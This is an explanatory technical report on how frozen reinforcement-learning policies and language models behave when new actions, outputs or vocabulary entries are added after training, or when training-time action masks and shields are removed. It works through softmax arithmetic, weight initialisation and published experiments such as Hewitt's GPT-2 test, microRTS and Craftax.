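# What a trained reinforcement-learning policy does when it is given new actuators

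## What does it mean to give a trained policy an action it never had?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games or control robots. A policy is the part of such a program that picks the actions. Most policies learn with a fixed list of actions, but the list can grow after training ends. For example, a factory might add a gripper to a robot arm, a game update might add a command, or an administrator might let a software agent delete files. This report is about what happens next if nobody retrains the policy.

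### A robot that drives

A small robot works in a warehouse. At each moment the warehouse has a *state*, which includes the positions of the robot, shelves and people, and the robot's battery charge. The robot's sensors provide an *observation*, which may leave out part of the state. The robot then takes one of four *actions*: drive a metre north, east, south or west. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the engineers wrote, such as +1 for arriving at the right shelf and −0.01 for every step. The rewards of a whole trip add up to its *return*. A trip of 20 steps earns 0.80 and a trip of 35 steps earns 0.65, so a policy with a high return takes short routes.

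The policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In training, an algorithm runs the robot through many trips and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. The policy is *frozen* once the engineers stop adjusting the weights and install the network on the robot.

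Now the company bolts a lifting fork to the front of the robot. The fork is an *actuator*, meaning anything through which a policy's output acts on the world, such as a motor, a valve, a game command or a software call. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, gives the standard formal description of a reinforcement-learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a distribution of starting states. A policy for that problem maps each state to an action in the set. The warehouse robot's set has four actions, and "lift" is not one of them, so its trained policy does not specify what to do with the fork.

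If the engineers made the reward depend only on the state of the warehouse, which is a common simplification, it already covers any state that results from using the fork. If the reward also depends on the action, someone has to add an entry for the new action.

In reinforcement learning, a robot's motors, wheels and sensors usually count as part of the environment, and the agent ends where its output signals leave it. Fitting a fork therefore changes the environment and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy can affect the fork only through a new wire or line of code, and a person has to decide what that code does.

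Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, saves a policy's action set in the same file as its weights. When a user loads the policy with a new environment, the library compares the two action sets and stops with an error if they differ. A policy trained with four actions therefore fails to load for a robot with five.

### From scores to actions

What an engineer can do about this depends on how the network's numbers turn into actions. For a discrete list, such as the four directions, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per action, a *logit*. A formula named *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

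probability of action *a* = exp(logit of *a*) / sum of exp(logit) over all actions

Suppose the shelf lies to the north and slightly to the east, and the network produces these scores:

| Action | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 7.39 | 64.4% |
| East | 1 | 2.72 | 23.7% |
| South | 0 | 1.00 | 8.7% |
| West | −1 | 0.37 | 3.2% |

The exponentials sum to 11.48, and 7.39 divided by 11.48 gives the 64.4% for north. The robot can draw an action at random with these probabilities, or it can always take the action with the highest score, the *greedy choice*, which here is north. The formula works for any number of actions, but a fifth action needs a fifth logit, and the network has no output that computes one.

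Other methods train a network to predict *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward expected from taking that action once and then following the policy. If the shelf is 26 metres due north with a clear path, driving north has a Q-value of 0.74. Each other direction has 0.72, because a wrong step adds two steps to the trip, the step itself and one to undo it. The greedy choice is north, however small its lead. This network also has one output per action, and it has no prediction for lifting.

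Motors often take continuous commands instead, such as a speed between −1 and 1. For these, the network usually produces an average command for each motor, and a separate number sets how widely the actual commands vary around that average. A left wheel with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets commands that fall mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. In the discrete case, the policy chooses between "lift" and the four driving actions, so it can go a whole day without picking "lift". A fork motor on a continuous channel receives a command at every step alongside the wheels, even if that command is zero.

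### Five ways to connect the fork

The company can leave the fork idle, control it with an output the policy already has, add an output for it, use an output that training blocked or left unconnected, or include a description of the fork in the policy's input. There is no reason to expect the policy to behave the same way in each case.

Leaving the fork idle means sending it a *neutral command*, one that keeps an actuator inactive or in a safe position. Atari games have one built in. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, which documents a standard interface to those games, lists 18 actions, and action 0 is "NOOP", for no operation. While the fork is idle, the network still computes the same action from the same observation, although the robot is now heavier and longer. The neutral command has to be chosen carefully, because zero current keeps a lowered fork still but may let a raised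 one sink.

An engineer can drive the fork from an existing output without changing the network. For example, they could make the fork rise whenever the policy outputs "north", or disconnect "west" from the wheels and use it for the fork instead. The saved policy still loads and the robot runs, but one of the old outputs now has a consequence it never had in training. Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, tested something similar in a simulated maze. Their agent moves by combining several actuators, each of which pushes it in one direction, and a scaling step converts the network's output values into positions on the list of actuators. When the researchers lengthened the list without retraining, the network kept the same number of outputs, but a given value could now produce a different movement. They could not run the test with additional network outputs, because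 the saved network no longer fitted the larger design.

An engineer can get past that obstacle by enlarging the network by hand. In OpenAI's small example of a policy network, the layer before the last has 64 units. Each action then takes 64 weights and one constant in the final layer, or 260 numbers for four directions. A fifth output needs 65 more, which training has not supplied. The engineer may fill them with zeros, random values, or a copy of the weights for "north", and the policy's first response to the fork depends on that choice. The result is an *untrained output*, one that no training signal has shaped. Some designs allow for a changing action set from the start. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) has the policy choose in an abstract space of action representations, and a separate decoder turns the choice into a concrete action. When the action set changes, the decoder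 changes and the policy can stay the same. But learning the new decoder is a form of training, even if the policy itself stays frozen.

Often the policy network doesn't need to be enlarged, because it already has an output for the new action. This is clearest in games, where the legal moves vary from one moment to the next. Programmers merge every move that could ever be legal into one list, which for the strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries. To keep the policy from picking an illegal move, they use an *action mask*, a filter outside the network that sets the probability of forbidden actions to almost zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose logits are all 1, so each has a probability of 25%. The mask replaces the third logit with minus one hundred million, and the probabilities of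 the other three actions rise to 33% each.

The mask also changes training. Suppose the policy takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without the mask, the gradient is 0.75 for the first logit, which raises it, and −0.25 for each of the other three, which lowers them. With the mask, Huang and Ontañón calculate 0.67 for the first, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and exactly zero for the third. An action that is masked only occasionally is still trained the rest of the time. An output that is masked throughout training gets no training of its own, so it is as untrained as a newly added one. Its logit can still drift, because all the outputs share the layers beneath it and those layers keep changing.

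A *dead output* existed in training and the policy could select it, but it was connected to nothing. In Atari, for example, most games expose only the actions that have an effect by default, but a user can switch on all 18, and the policy then trains with some buttons that do nothing. If the warehouse robot had trained with a dead "lift" output, each use would have wasted a step and reduced the reward by 0.01, so training would have pushed the policy away from it. That tendency would still be in the weights after a technician connected the fork, when it might no longer be right.

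Spare outputs have become routine in robotics, where one network often serves several kinds of robot. π0.5, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions, always produces 32 numbers, enough for two arms and a moving base. According to *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026), two common set-ups use only eight and seven of these, and a constant fills the rest. *PDRVLA* (2026) presents a similar model with 58 outputs, and its training ignores any that a given robot's controller does not support. A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), describes this as typical of models that pad the unused positions with zeros. Such models learn mostly from recorded demonstrations instead of reward, but they raise the same problem when somebody attaches a second arm. The outputs for that arm may never have been trained, or they may have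 been trained extensively on a different robot with two arms, and it is only possible to tell which from the training records.

The remaining option has to be part of the design before training begins. *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) notes that the standard approach assumes a fixed action set and needs extensive retraining for a new one. It presents a policy that receives the list of available actions as an input. Each action is described by a set of numbers, which a separate network computes from recordings of the action in use, such as videos or traces of movement. The policy scores each description against the current state, and a softmax runs over however many scores there are. The same scoring function, with the same weights, handles every action, so a fifth action needs a description but no new weights. A warehouse robot of this kind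 would receive recordings of the fork at work along with recordings of the four drives, which the ordinary four-output robot has no input for.

### Frozen weights, unfrozen behaviour

A frozen policy's weights stay fixed, but its behavior can vary. It responds to what it observes, and if it samples its actions, it may act differently in two identical situations. Some policies also have a memory. In Stable-Baselines3, the function that gets a policy's next action can take a hidden state, a set of numbers left over from the previous step, and return an updated one, so earlier events can affect what the robot does now. A policy with such a memory could in principle respond to the effects of a new actuator within a single episode, whereas a policy without one computes its output from the current observation alone. Planners choose actions by predicting the results with a model, so they need no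 stored score for each action.

Once somebody has settled how the fork is connected to the policy, the remaining questions are what the policy does and what that means for safety. The robot may leave the fork alone, raise and lower it at random, get worse at driving, or lift pallets sensibly. The *inability argument* holds that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. This seems right for some harms, since a robot that cannot aim its fork will not carry off a chosen pallet. But the same robot may still raise the fork while it drives under a loaded shelf, so it is not obvious whether its incompetence should count as a safeguard or as the cause of an accident.

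## Why does one policy ignore a new action while another chooses it all the time?

Suppose the engineers enlarge the warehouse robot's network by hand and fill the 65 new numbers with zeros. The logit for "lift" is then 0 in every state. How often the robot lifts its fork depends on how that 0 compares with the four trained logits, and two robots that drive identically can differ completely in how often they lift.

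### The level of the old logits

When a fifth action joins the list, softmax has one more term in its sum:

probability of the new action = exp(new logit) / (old sum + exp(new logit))

The old sum is the sum of the exponentials for the four driving actions. Each driving action's exponential stays the same but is now divided by a larger sum, so all four probabilities shrink by the same factor. When the robot drives, it picks the four directions in the same proportions as before.

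For example, in a state where the trained logits are 5 for north, 2 for east, 1 for south and 0 for west, the exponentials sum to 159.5 and north has a probability of 93.0%. The new action, "lift", has a logit of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. Lift gets a probability of 1/160.5, or about 0.6%, and north falls to 92.5%.

Subtracting 10 from each of the trained logits gives −5, −8, −9 and −10. Every exponential becomes about 22,000 times smaller, and this factor cancels when each is divided by their sum. The robot with four actions therefore behaves exactly as it did, and no test of its driving could distinguish the two networks. But the four exponentials now sum to 0.0072, and a new logit of 0 still adds 1. "Lift" gets a probability of 1/1.0072, or about 99.3%, and the robot hardly drives.

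The reward does not determine which of these networks training will produce. Raising all the logits together changes no probability, so their gradients sum to zero in every state, as they do for the four logits in Huang and Ontañón's example without a mask. The overall level of the logits can still shift during training, because they share the layers beneath them and many training algorithms scale the update for each weight separately, so updates that should cancel may not. An engineer can check the level before connecting a new actuator by running the frozen network on recorded observations and computing the sum of the exponentials of the old logits for each one. If the sum is far above 1, the policy will rarely choose a new output filled with zeros, and if it is far below 1, the policy will choose that output almost every time.

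Even in the favourable case, a 0.6% chance of lifting the fork at each step becomes a large chance over a whole trip. If a trip has 200 steps and every step is like the one above, the probability that the robot never lifts its fork is 0.9938^200, or about 29%. That leaves a 71% chance of at least one lift, which could happen under a shelf.

A robot that acts greedily, always taking the action with the highest logit, never lifts in this state because north's logit is 5 and lift's is 0. With the lower logits, the highest old logit is −5, so the robot always lifts and never drives. A greedy robot chooses the new action only in states where its logit is higher than every old action's.

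Replacing the zeros with small random numbers would make the new logit vary slightly around 0 from state to state. This hardly matters when the best old logit is 5 or −5, but when it is close to 0, the random numbers determine where the robot lifts, in a pattern unrelated to pallets. Copying north's weights gives "lift" the same logit as north in every state, so in the example each gets 48%, whether the best old logit is 5 or −5.

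These calculations also apply to an output that a mask blocked throughout training, although they don't account for any drift in its logit. They don't cover a motor on a continuous channel.

### Three new words for GPT-2

People often add outputs to trained language models, which is nearly the same operation as adding actions to a policy. A language model scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, draws one entry and repeats. Each entry has its own list of weights, called an *embedding*, and its score, or logit, is the dot product of those weights and the previous layer's activations. A new word needs a new embedding, just as "lift" needed new weights.

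John Hewitt showed how badly this can go in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Stanford NLP, 2021). He used the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 125 million parameters. Its vocabulary has no entry for "Frodo", so it handles the name as three fragments. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" as whole words and did no further training. The software library he used, Hugging Face's Transformers, filled their embeddings with small random numbers, which was its default at the time. When he gave the model the opening "Dogs are great because they are", it continued with "Aragorn" four times, then "Frodo", then "Aragorn" again.

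This happened because the new words' logits were close to 0, while the old words' logits were all large and negative, like the robot's −5, −8, −9 and −10 but even lower. To see how common this was, Hewitt ran the model on Wikipedia text and calculated how much adding one new word with an embedding of zeros would change the distribution at each position. The change was almost zero at some positions and very large at many others. In some cases, the sum of the exponentials of the old logits was so close to zero that the calculation failed until he added a tiny constant, 10⁻³⁰.

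The larger GPT-2-large did not have the problem. The predicted change was around zero at every position Hewitt checked, so its old sums were large compared with 1. He also saw no flood of new words from it. The small model's English was intact too, in that its old weights were unchanged and its old words kept their proportions to one another, so the difference should not be credited to the larger model's better grasp of English. Hewitt's best guess is that the low level arises by accident during optimisation, and he thinks most language models do not have it.

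His analysis holds only until a new word first appears in the text. After that, the word is part of the model's input, and its input embedding is also untrained, so the behaviour is hard to predict. The same limit applies to the robot. The softmax formula gives the probability of its first lift from a familiar state. Once the fork is up, it may block a camera or shift the robot's weight, and the network then computes its logits from observations unlike any in training.

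The arithmetic is the same for a policy as for GPT-2, because softmax works the same way however the network learned its logits. But GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in human text, without any reward, and it chooses among some 50,000 outputs. Hewitt's result shows that a real trained network can have logits low enough for an untrained output to dominate the choice, but it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning produces such a policy. Estimating that would require measurements on policies.

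A larger test gave an equally drastic result. In *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models*, Mundra, Kishore and colleagues (2024) added about 25,000 word fragments to the 32,000 already in the vocabulary of Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, to improve its German, Russian, Hindi and Tamil. They tested it before any further training. With random embeddings for the new fragments, the model scored 0 on translation, summarisation and answering questions in English. When each new embedding was the average of the old ones, it scored 77.4 on the English questions. On a test of whether one English sentence follows from another, it got 33.3% with random embeddings, the same as guessing among three answers, and 60.5% with averages. Given the opening "I don't want to eat", the original model continued "the same thing every day",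 and the expanded one produced a repeated string in a non-Latin script.

The additions were meant for other languages and left the weights behind the model's English unchanged. A policy could fail at its old task in the same way, with its old weights unchanged, because it chooses a new action at steps where it needs an old one.

Mundra and colleagues also expanded RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, and random embeddings did almost no damage. It scored 85.8% on the English sentence test with random embeddings and 85.5% with averages. But they had trained RoBERTa on each task before measuring it, so it had a chance to recover. Hewitt observed this recovery when he added 100 words to each of four models and trained them further. In the affected models, the first training steps mostly lowered the probability of the new words, a correction that a frozen policy doesn't get.

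### Setting the new weights to the average of the old

Hewitt recommends starting each new embedding at the average of all the existing ones. The new logit is then the average of the old logits, so it moves up and down with them and their level stops mattering. The remedy also comes with a guarantee. By a standard result called Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. If there are *n* old outputs and *S* is their old sum, the new output adds at most *S/n*, and therefore:

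probability of the new action ≤ (S/n) / (S + S/n) = 1/(n + 1)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 words this is 0.002%, small enough to ignore. When Hewitt repeated his test with averages and a little noise, GPT-2 continued his sentence about dogs with the English phrase "icky and don't tend to get in the way much".

For four actions, the same bound is 20%, which the new action reaches only if all four old logits are equal. In the example with logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 2, its exponential is 7.39, and "lift" gets a probability of 7.39/166.9, or 4.4%. That is seven times its probability with zeros at the higher level, and it produces about nine lifts over 200 such steps. In a state where the robot has less reason to prefer one direction, such as the earlier one with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probability is 12.6%. Averaging therefore makes the new action most likely where the trained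 policy has the weakest preference, which may well include the crowded corners where a moving fork does most harm.

| Weights for "lift" | Trained logits 5, 2, 1, 0 | Trained logits −5, −8, −9, −10 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.6% | 99.3% | Never lifts at the higher level, always at the lower |
| Copy of north | 48.2% | 48.2% | Tie between "lift" and north |
| Average of all four | 4.4% | 4.4% | Never lifts |

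The bound also rises with the number of new actions. If *k* new actions all start at the average, their combined probability can be as high as k/(n + k). If the fork had four commands of its own, the policy could choose them on up to half of all steps. For the 25,000 fragments added to Llama 2, the limit is 44%, although a model that strongly favours one word will stay far below it.

Greedy choice is safer here. Mundra and colleagues prove that the old greedy choice stands, however many outputs are added, if each new output's weights are a weighted average of the old ones, with non-negative shares that sum to one. The plain average is one case of this. Each new logit is then the same weighted average of the old logits, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Like Hewitt's analysis, the proof covers inputs made only of old words.

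They also prove a partial converse. If the new weights are not such an average, some set of activations makes the new output higher than every old one. In a small policy, random weights will almost never be such an average. Four lists of 64 weights are four points in a 64-dimensional space, and their averages fill at most a three-dimensional region of it. The proof does not show whether the robot ever meets a state that produces activations that make the new output the highest.

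The library that Hewitt used has since changed its default. Hugging Face's *模型*, the Chinese edition of its page on models from when version 4.56.2 was the stable release, lists an option called "mean_resizing". This option is on by default and draws new embeddings from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the old ones. Hugging Face's *Models*, the English page for version 5.10.1, still describes the option and links to Hewitt's post. Both pages claim that the new words then don't affect the probabilities of the generated text. That is too strong, because softmax gives every output some probability. Hewitt also notes that his bound no longer holds when the new embeddings contain noise, though he found that noise seemed to do no harm in practice. PyTorch's *resize_token_embeddings* documents a similar function in the torchtune library, which sets new embeddings to the mean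 of the old ones, without noise.

Someone who adds a word with current software is therefore unlikely to repeat the Aragorn result by accident. The engineer with the fork is less protected. Stable-Baselines3 rejects a changed action set, so the engineer has to enlarge the policy by hand and choose the starting weights, and defaults that suit a vocabulary of 50,000 can work poorly for a robot with four directions.

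### Q-values and the sign of the reward

A network that predicts Q-values has the same weakness, and its effect depends on how the engineers wrote the reward. In an invented task that never ends, the robot receives −1 at every step. Engineers usually apply a *discount* to such tasks, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.95, the next reward counts in full, the one after it for 95%, the one after that for about 90%, and so on, so the total is −1/(1 − 0.95), or −20. After training, the outputs for the four driving actions are therefore around −20 and differ from one another only by how much a good or bad move changes the total. A new output near 0 is larger than all of them, so the greedy policy chooses "lift" in every state.

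If the engineers had written +1 instead of −1, the four outputs would sit around +20, and the robot would never lift. The two versions can reward exactly the same driving, because adding 2 to every reward in an endless task raises the value of every action by 40 and leaves their order unchanged. As with the logits, the trained behaviour reveals nothing about the number that decides what happens to the fork. (In a task that can end early the two versions do differ, since −1 a step favours finishing quickly and +1 favours carrying on.)

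The warehouse robot's original reward, which has no discount, can produce both outcomes in the same robot. The Q-value of driving straight to the shelf is 0.74 at 26 metres but −0.20 at 120 metres, where the step penalties add up to more than the reward for arriving. An output that stays at 0 is therefore below the value of driving on trips shorter than 100 metres and above it on longer ones. A greedy robot sent 120 metres would choose "lift" on its first step. Lifting brings the shelf no closer, so the robot would keep choosing it unless the raised fork changed the observation enough to alter the scores. Engineers would miss this fault if they tested the new fork only on short trips.

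Giving the new output the average of the old outputs' weights would prevent this, because the new action's Q-value would then be the average of the four old ones, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The robot would still sometimes lift if it acts at random on some steps, as many programs trained on Q-values do. If it picks at random from all five actions on 5% of steps, those random choices alone will make it lift on 1% of all steps, whatever the Q-values are.

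A new output at 0 when the real values are near −20 closely resembles a technique called *optimistic initial values*. To make a learning agent explore, engineers can start all its Q-values higher than any reward could justify. The agent tries the action with the highest estimate, gets less than predicted, lowers the estimate and moves on to another, until it has tried them all. A robot that was still learning would go back to driving after some useless lifts of the fork. The frozen robot can't lower its inflated estimate, so it keeps lifting.

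### Actions missing from the data

Researchers have studied uncorrected value estimates in *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot gather more. The action set stays the same, but some actions may never appear in the records, or never in certain states. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) found that standard algorithms can give such actions wildly unrealistic values, a problem they named *extrapolation error*.

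Q-learning can overestimate the value of a new action because of how it computes its targets. To update an action's value, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted value of whichever action has the highest estimated value in the next state. If the training data never includes that next action, its value is whatever the network happens to output, and the update passes the error back to the previous step. Even if the errors initially have no bias in either direction, taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high.

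Fujimoto and colleagues state that when a table holds one value for each state and action, Q-learning from fixed records arrives at the values that would be correct if every unrecorded action ended the task at once with a reward equal to its initial value. In the task with −1 at every step, suppose the records cover all the driving actions but no lifts, and every value starts at 0. Lifting then keeps its value of 0 in every state. Driving gets −1 + 0.95 × 0 = −1, far from its true value of −20. The greedy choice is therefore "lift" in every state.

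That second error affects offline learning but not the frozen robot. If the engineers add the fork after training has ended, no update carries the new output's value back into the others. Driving keeps its correct value of −20, and the faulty output does harm only because it is the largest. Removing "lift" with a mask or a neutral command would fully restore the robot's old driving, whereas the offline learner would still have the wrong values for its old actions.

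Fujimoto and colleagues tested the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous motor commands. They used an algorithm called DDPG, which trains one network to estimate Q-values and a second to output the commands that the first rates highest. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent that could act in the simulation produced the records, and another learned from those records alone:

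- The records came from a million steps of training with a lot of random noise in the commands, so that they covered many states and actions. The offline agent's value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed worse than the agent that had gathered the data.
- Both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data, and only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial.
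- The records came from an agent that was already expert. The offline agent soon began to output commands that the expert would not have given, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

The second experiment is the most informative because almost the only difference between the agents was which one chose the recorded commands. When the acting agent overrated a command, it tried the command and corrected its estimate from the result. The offline agent couldn't do this, so its mistakes remained. In the third experiment, the data showed excellent behaviour, but an expert repeats good commands and leaves most others untried, so the estimates for those were never checked. A well-trained policy's own history has the same gap, as with the warehouse robot, whose recorded deliveries never include a lift.

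The problem also occurs when the agent picks actions from a list, as in Atari games, rather than issuing continuous commands. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on several Atari games, using records from a single policy in each game. The methods did worse than both the policy that produced the records and a standard Q-learning agent that could play for itself. The paper attributes the poor results to unstable value estimates.

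Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the agent to actions like those in its records. A network proposes commands that resemble the recorded ones for the current state, and after a small adjustment to these commands, the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. In the three Hopper experiments, this agent matched or outperformed the one that had supplied the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. A version for discrete actions outperformed all the earlier methods in the Atari comparison. On the warehouse robot, a filter of this kind would leave the fork idle, however high the Q-value of lifting, because no record contains a lift.

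## What happened when blocked game actions were unblocked after training?

A filter that keeps the fork idle works only while it is switched on. Game-playing programs often use such filters, called action masks, and several research groups have trained policies with a mask and then tested them without it. A user can also remove the mask by accident. The package sb3-contrib, a companion to Stable-Baselines3, applies masks automatically during training, but afterwards the user has to pass the mask in each time the policy picks an action. The argument is optional, and if the user omits it, every blocked action becomes available.

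### Why a blocked output learns nothing

In Huang and Ontañón's example with four actions, the gradient for the blocked third action's logit was exactly zero. A gradient measures how much the result would change if the logit changed slightly. The mask overwrites the logit, so the result is the same whether its original value was 1, 5 or −20, and training gets no signal for adjusting it.

Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct policy gradient if the mask counts as part of the policy. Training therefore improves the network and the mask together, and the proof guarantees nothing about the network alone.

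Masking an action during training can distort a policy's preferences once the mask is removed. Suppose a policy has four actions, all with logits of 1, and the third is masked. The policy takes the first action, receives a reward of 1, and training adds the whole gradient to the logits. The first logit rises to 1.67, the second and fourth fall to 0.67, and the third stays at 1. If the mask is then removed, the third action has a probability of 23%, while the second and fourth have 16% each. The policy has never tried the third action, but it is more likely to choose it than the two legal ones because the update lowered only their logits. Without a mask during training, the same update would have left all three at 17%.

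### Harvesting without the mask

Huang and Ontañón tested mask removal in microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The task was to harvest resources. A worker earned 1 point for picking up a resource and another for returning it to base, and a game lasted at most 200 steps. They trained policies for 500,000 steps with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They used square maps of four sizes and ran each setup with four random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

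The policy gives an order in this game by selecting a cell of the map, and the unit in that cell carries out the order. The network has one output per cell for this choice, but usually only two cells, those of the base and the worker, hold a unit that can take orders. The mask blocked all other cells and restricted attack targets in the same way, but the policy could still choose an impossible direction for a move.

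| Map | Outputs for selecting a unit | Return with mask | Return without mask | Invalid selections per episode without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 128.76 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150.06 |

Without the mask, the policy kept 84% of its return on the smallest map and 43% on the two largest. On the three larger maps, it spent most of its steps giving orders to cells with no usable unit. Attempts to command the opponent's units were counted separately. There were about 18 per episode on the smallest map and fewer than one on the two largest.

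Huang and Ontañón conclude that the policy still behaves "to some extent", which seems fair. On the largest map, the policy selected a usable unit about a quarter of the time, assuming the episodes ran for all 200 steps, whereas random selection would do so once in 288 attempts.

They also write that the policy that had lost its mask did significantly better than policies trained without a mask and penalised for invalid choices. This holds on the three larger maps, where none of the penalised policies scored above 1.00. But on the smallest map, a policy trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored 40.00, while the policy that had lost its mask scored 33.53. That map was small enough for the penalised policy to learn by trial and error which selections were valid, so it didn't depend on a mask.

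Softmax explains part of the loss on larger maps. If the worker's cell has a logit 5.25 higher than that of every blocked cell, and the base's cell has a logit too low to matter, a policy that samples its actions selects the worker 93% of the time on the smallest map, which has 14 blocked cells, and 25% of the time on the largest, which has 574. A greedy policy would select the worker every time on both maps.

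The outputs for blocked cells also differ in how much training they received. A cell becomes selectable whenever one of the player's units stands on it, so the outputs for cells on the worker's route received some training. The worker starts near the resources and probably never visited most of the largest map, which would have left hundreds of outputs blocked throughout training. Those outputs are the closest match to an actuator unlocked after training, but the published counts do not separate them from the outputs for cells on the route.

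*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the poor results to the way training computes the update. Huang and Ontañón had also tried a "naive" version of masking, in which the mask restricts the policy's choices but the gradient comes from the unmasked probabilities. In the four-action example, after the first action is rewarded, the blocked action gets a gradient of −0.25, so its logit falls. The 2023 paper proves that the two updates differ only by a term that acts on the probabilities of the blocked actions, and infers that this term causes the poor results after the mask is removed. It also presents an algorithm that selects actions through the mask but optimises the unmasked policy. In the same game, that algorithm outperformed the others even after the researchers removed the mask.

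### A much larger drop in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) report far worse results in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a character gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through nine floors. It has 43 actions, but usually only five to eight are valid at any moment. They also used a MiniHack task with 11 actions, in which a character has to get through rooms and doors to a staircase.

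With the mask on, the largest of the three networks scored 45.6 in Craftax and 1.0 in MiniHack. In the test the paper describes as removing the mask, it scored −0.9 in Craftax and 0.3 in MiniHack. The two smaller networks scored 30.4 and 38.3 in Craftax with the mask on, and both also fell to −0.9 in that test.

It is unclear whether the low scores show the effect of removing the mask or of replacing it with a bad one. They are listed under "predicted" masks. For some policies, the researchers had trained an extra part of the network to predict which actions were valid, and at test time its predictions replaced the game's own mask. The policies that collapsed had trained with the game's mask but without this predictor. In their appendix, Zabounidis and colleagues blame the collapse on the missing predictor, but they don't explain what mask these policies received instead. The policies may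 have received no mask, or they may have received masks from an untrained predictor, which would have blocked actions more or less arbitrarily, including some that the policy needed.

Craftax rewards achievements and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. An invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty. The policies' return of −0.9 therefore matches a character that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing. Each of the four runs covered 10,240 episodes and the variation between runs rounds to zero, so the policies must have achieved almost nothing in nearly every episode.

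The "descend" command works only if the character stands on a ladder leading down and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. During the first fifth of training, the policy with the mask gave this command a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, but the mask blocked it. Without the mask, the policy would have wasted between a third and a half of its steps on this command alone. That would slow the character down badly, but it hardly explains a complete lack of achievements in a game that can last 100,000 steps. Either other invalid commands used up nearly all the remaining steps, or the test blocked commands that the policy needed. Until that is settled, the microRTS experiment is better evidence about the effect of simply removing a mask. Its policies lost between 16% and 57% of their return.

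The high probability of "descend" may have come from the mask, which let the policy try the command only where it worked, so training mostly raised the command's logit. The activations in the network's last shared layer were similar whether or not the command was valid, with a correlation of about 0.75 to 0.85, so the increase would have carried over to states where the command was useless. Training would not have corrected the error because the mask blocked the command in those states.

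A study of a different task also found that masked training leaves a policy less sensitive to what makes an action valid. In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026) trained two policies to assign computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers. One had a mask, and the other was penalised whenever it chose a server that could not take the task. The masked policy reached a reward of about 280, compared with 240 to 250 for the penalised one. The researchers also estimated how much each input contributed to the policies' decisions. Inputs that determine whether a server can take a task, such as its free memory, made up 52% of the total contribution in the masked policy and 60% in the penalised one.

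They then raised the number of servers beyond the range used in training while keeping the total capacity constant. With up to six servers, the masked policy placed slightly more of the tasks than the penalised policy. From seven servers on, its success rate dropped sharply and fell below the penalised policy's. Adding servers resembles connecting new actuators because each one gives the policy another choice. But it also left each server with less capacity, so the test can't show how much of the drop came from each change.

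### When the blocked action can do damage

An invalid action in microRTS or Craftax mostly wastes a step, but a command to a warehouse robot's fork moves it, and it may hit something. The game scores therefore measure the effect of wasted steps and are of little use for judging the risk of accidents.

Experiments with *shields* come closer. A shield blocks any action that is too likely to break a safety rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements one as an ordinary action mask, applied at every step of training. But the actions a shield blocks have real effects, and removing the shield lets the policy cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

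*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured that harm in a game with two competing snakes, where the shield kept the policy's snake from colliding. At regular intervals during training, the researchers ran 1,000 games without the shield and counted the policy's safety violations. A policy trained without a shield avoided violations better than those trained with one, and after 270,000 episodes it outperformed all of them in unshielded play. In one version of the shielded training, the policy lost 100 points whenever it chose a blocked action, but it still did not learn to avoid violations as well as the unshielded policy. The researchers suggest that this is because the penalty applies to actions that could lead to a collision, whereas the unshielded policy is punished for actions that immediately cause one. With the shield on, all the policies performed about equally well,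 so testing them only that way would not have revealed the difference.

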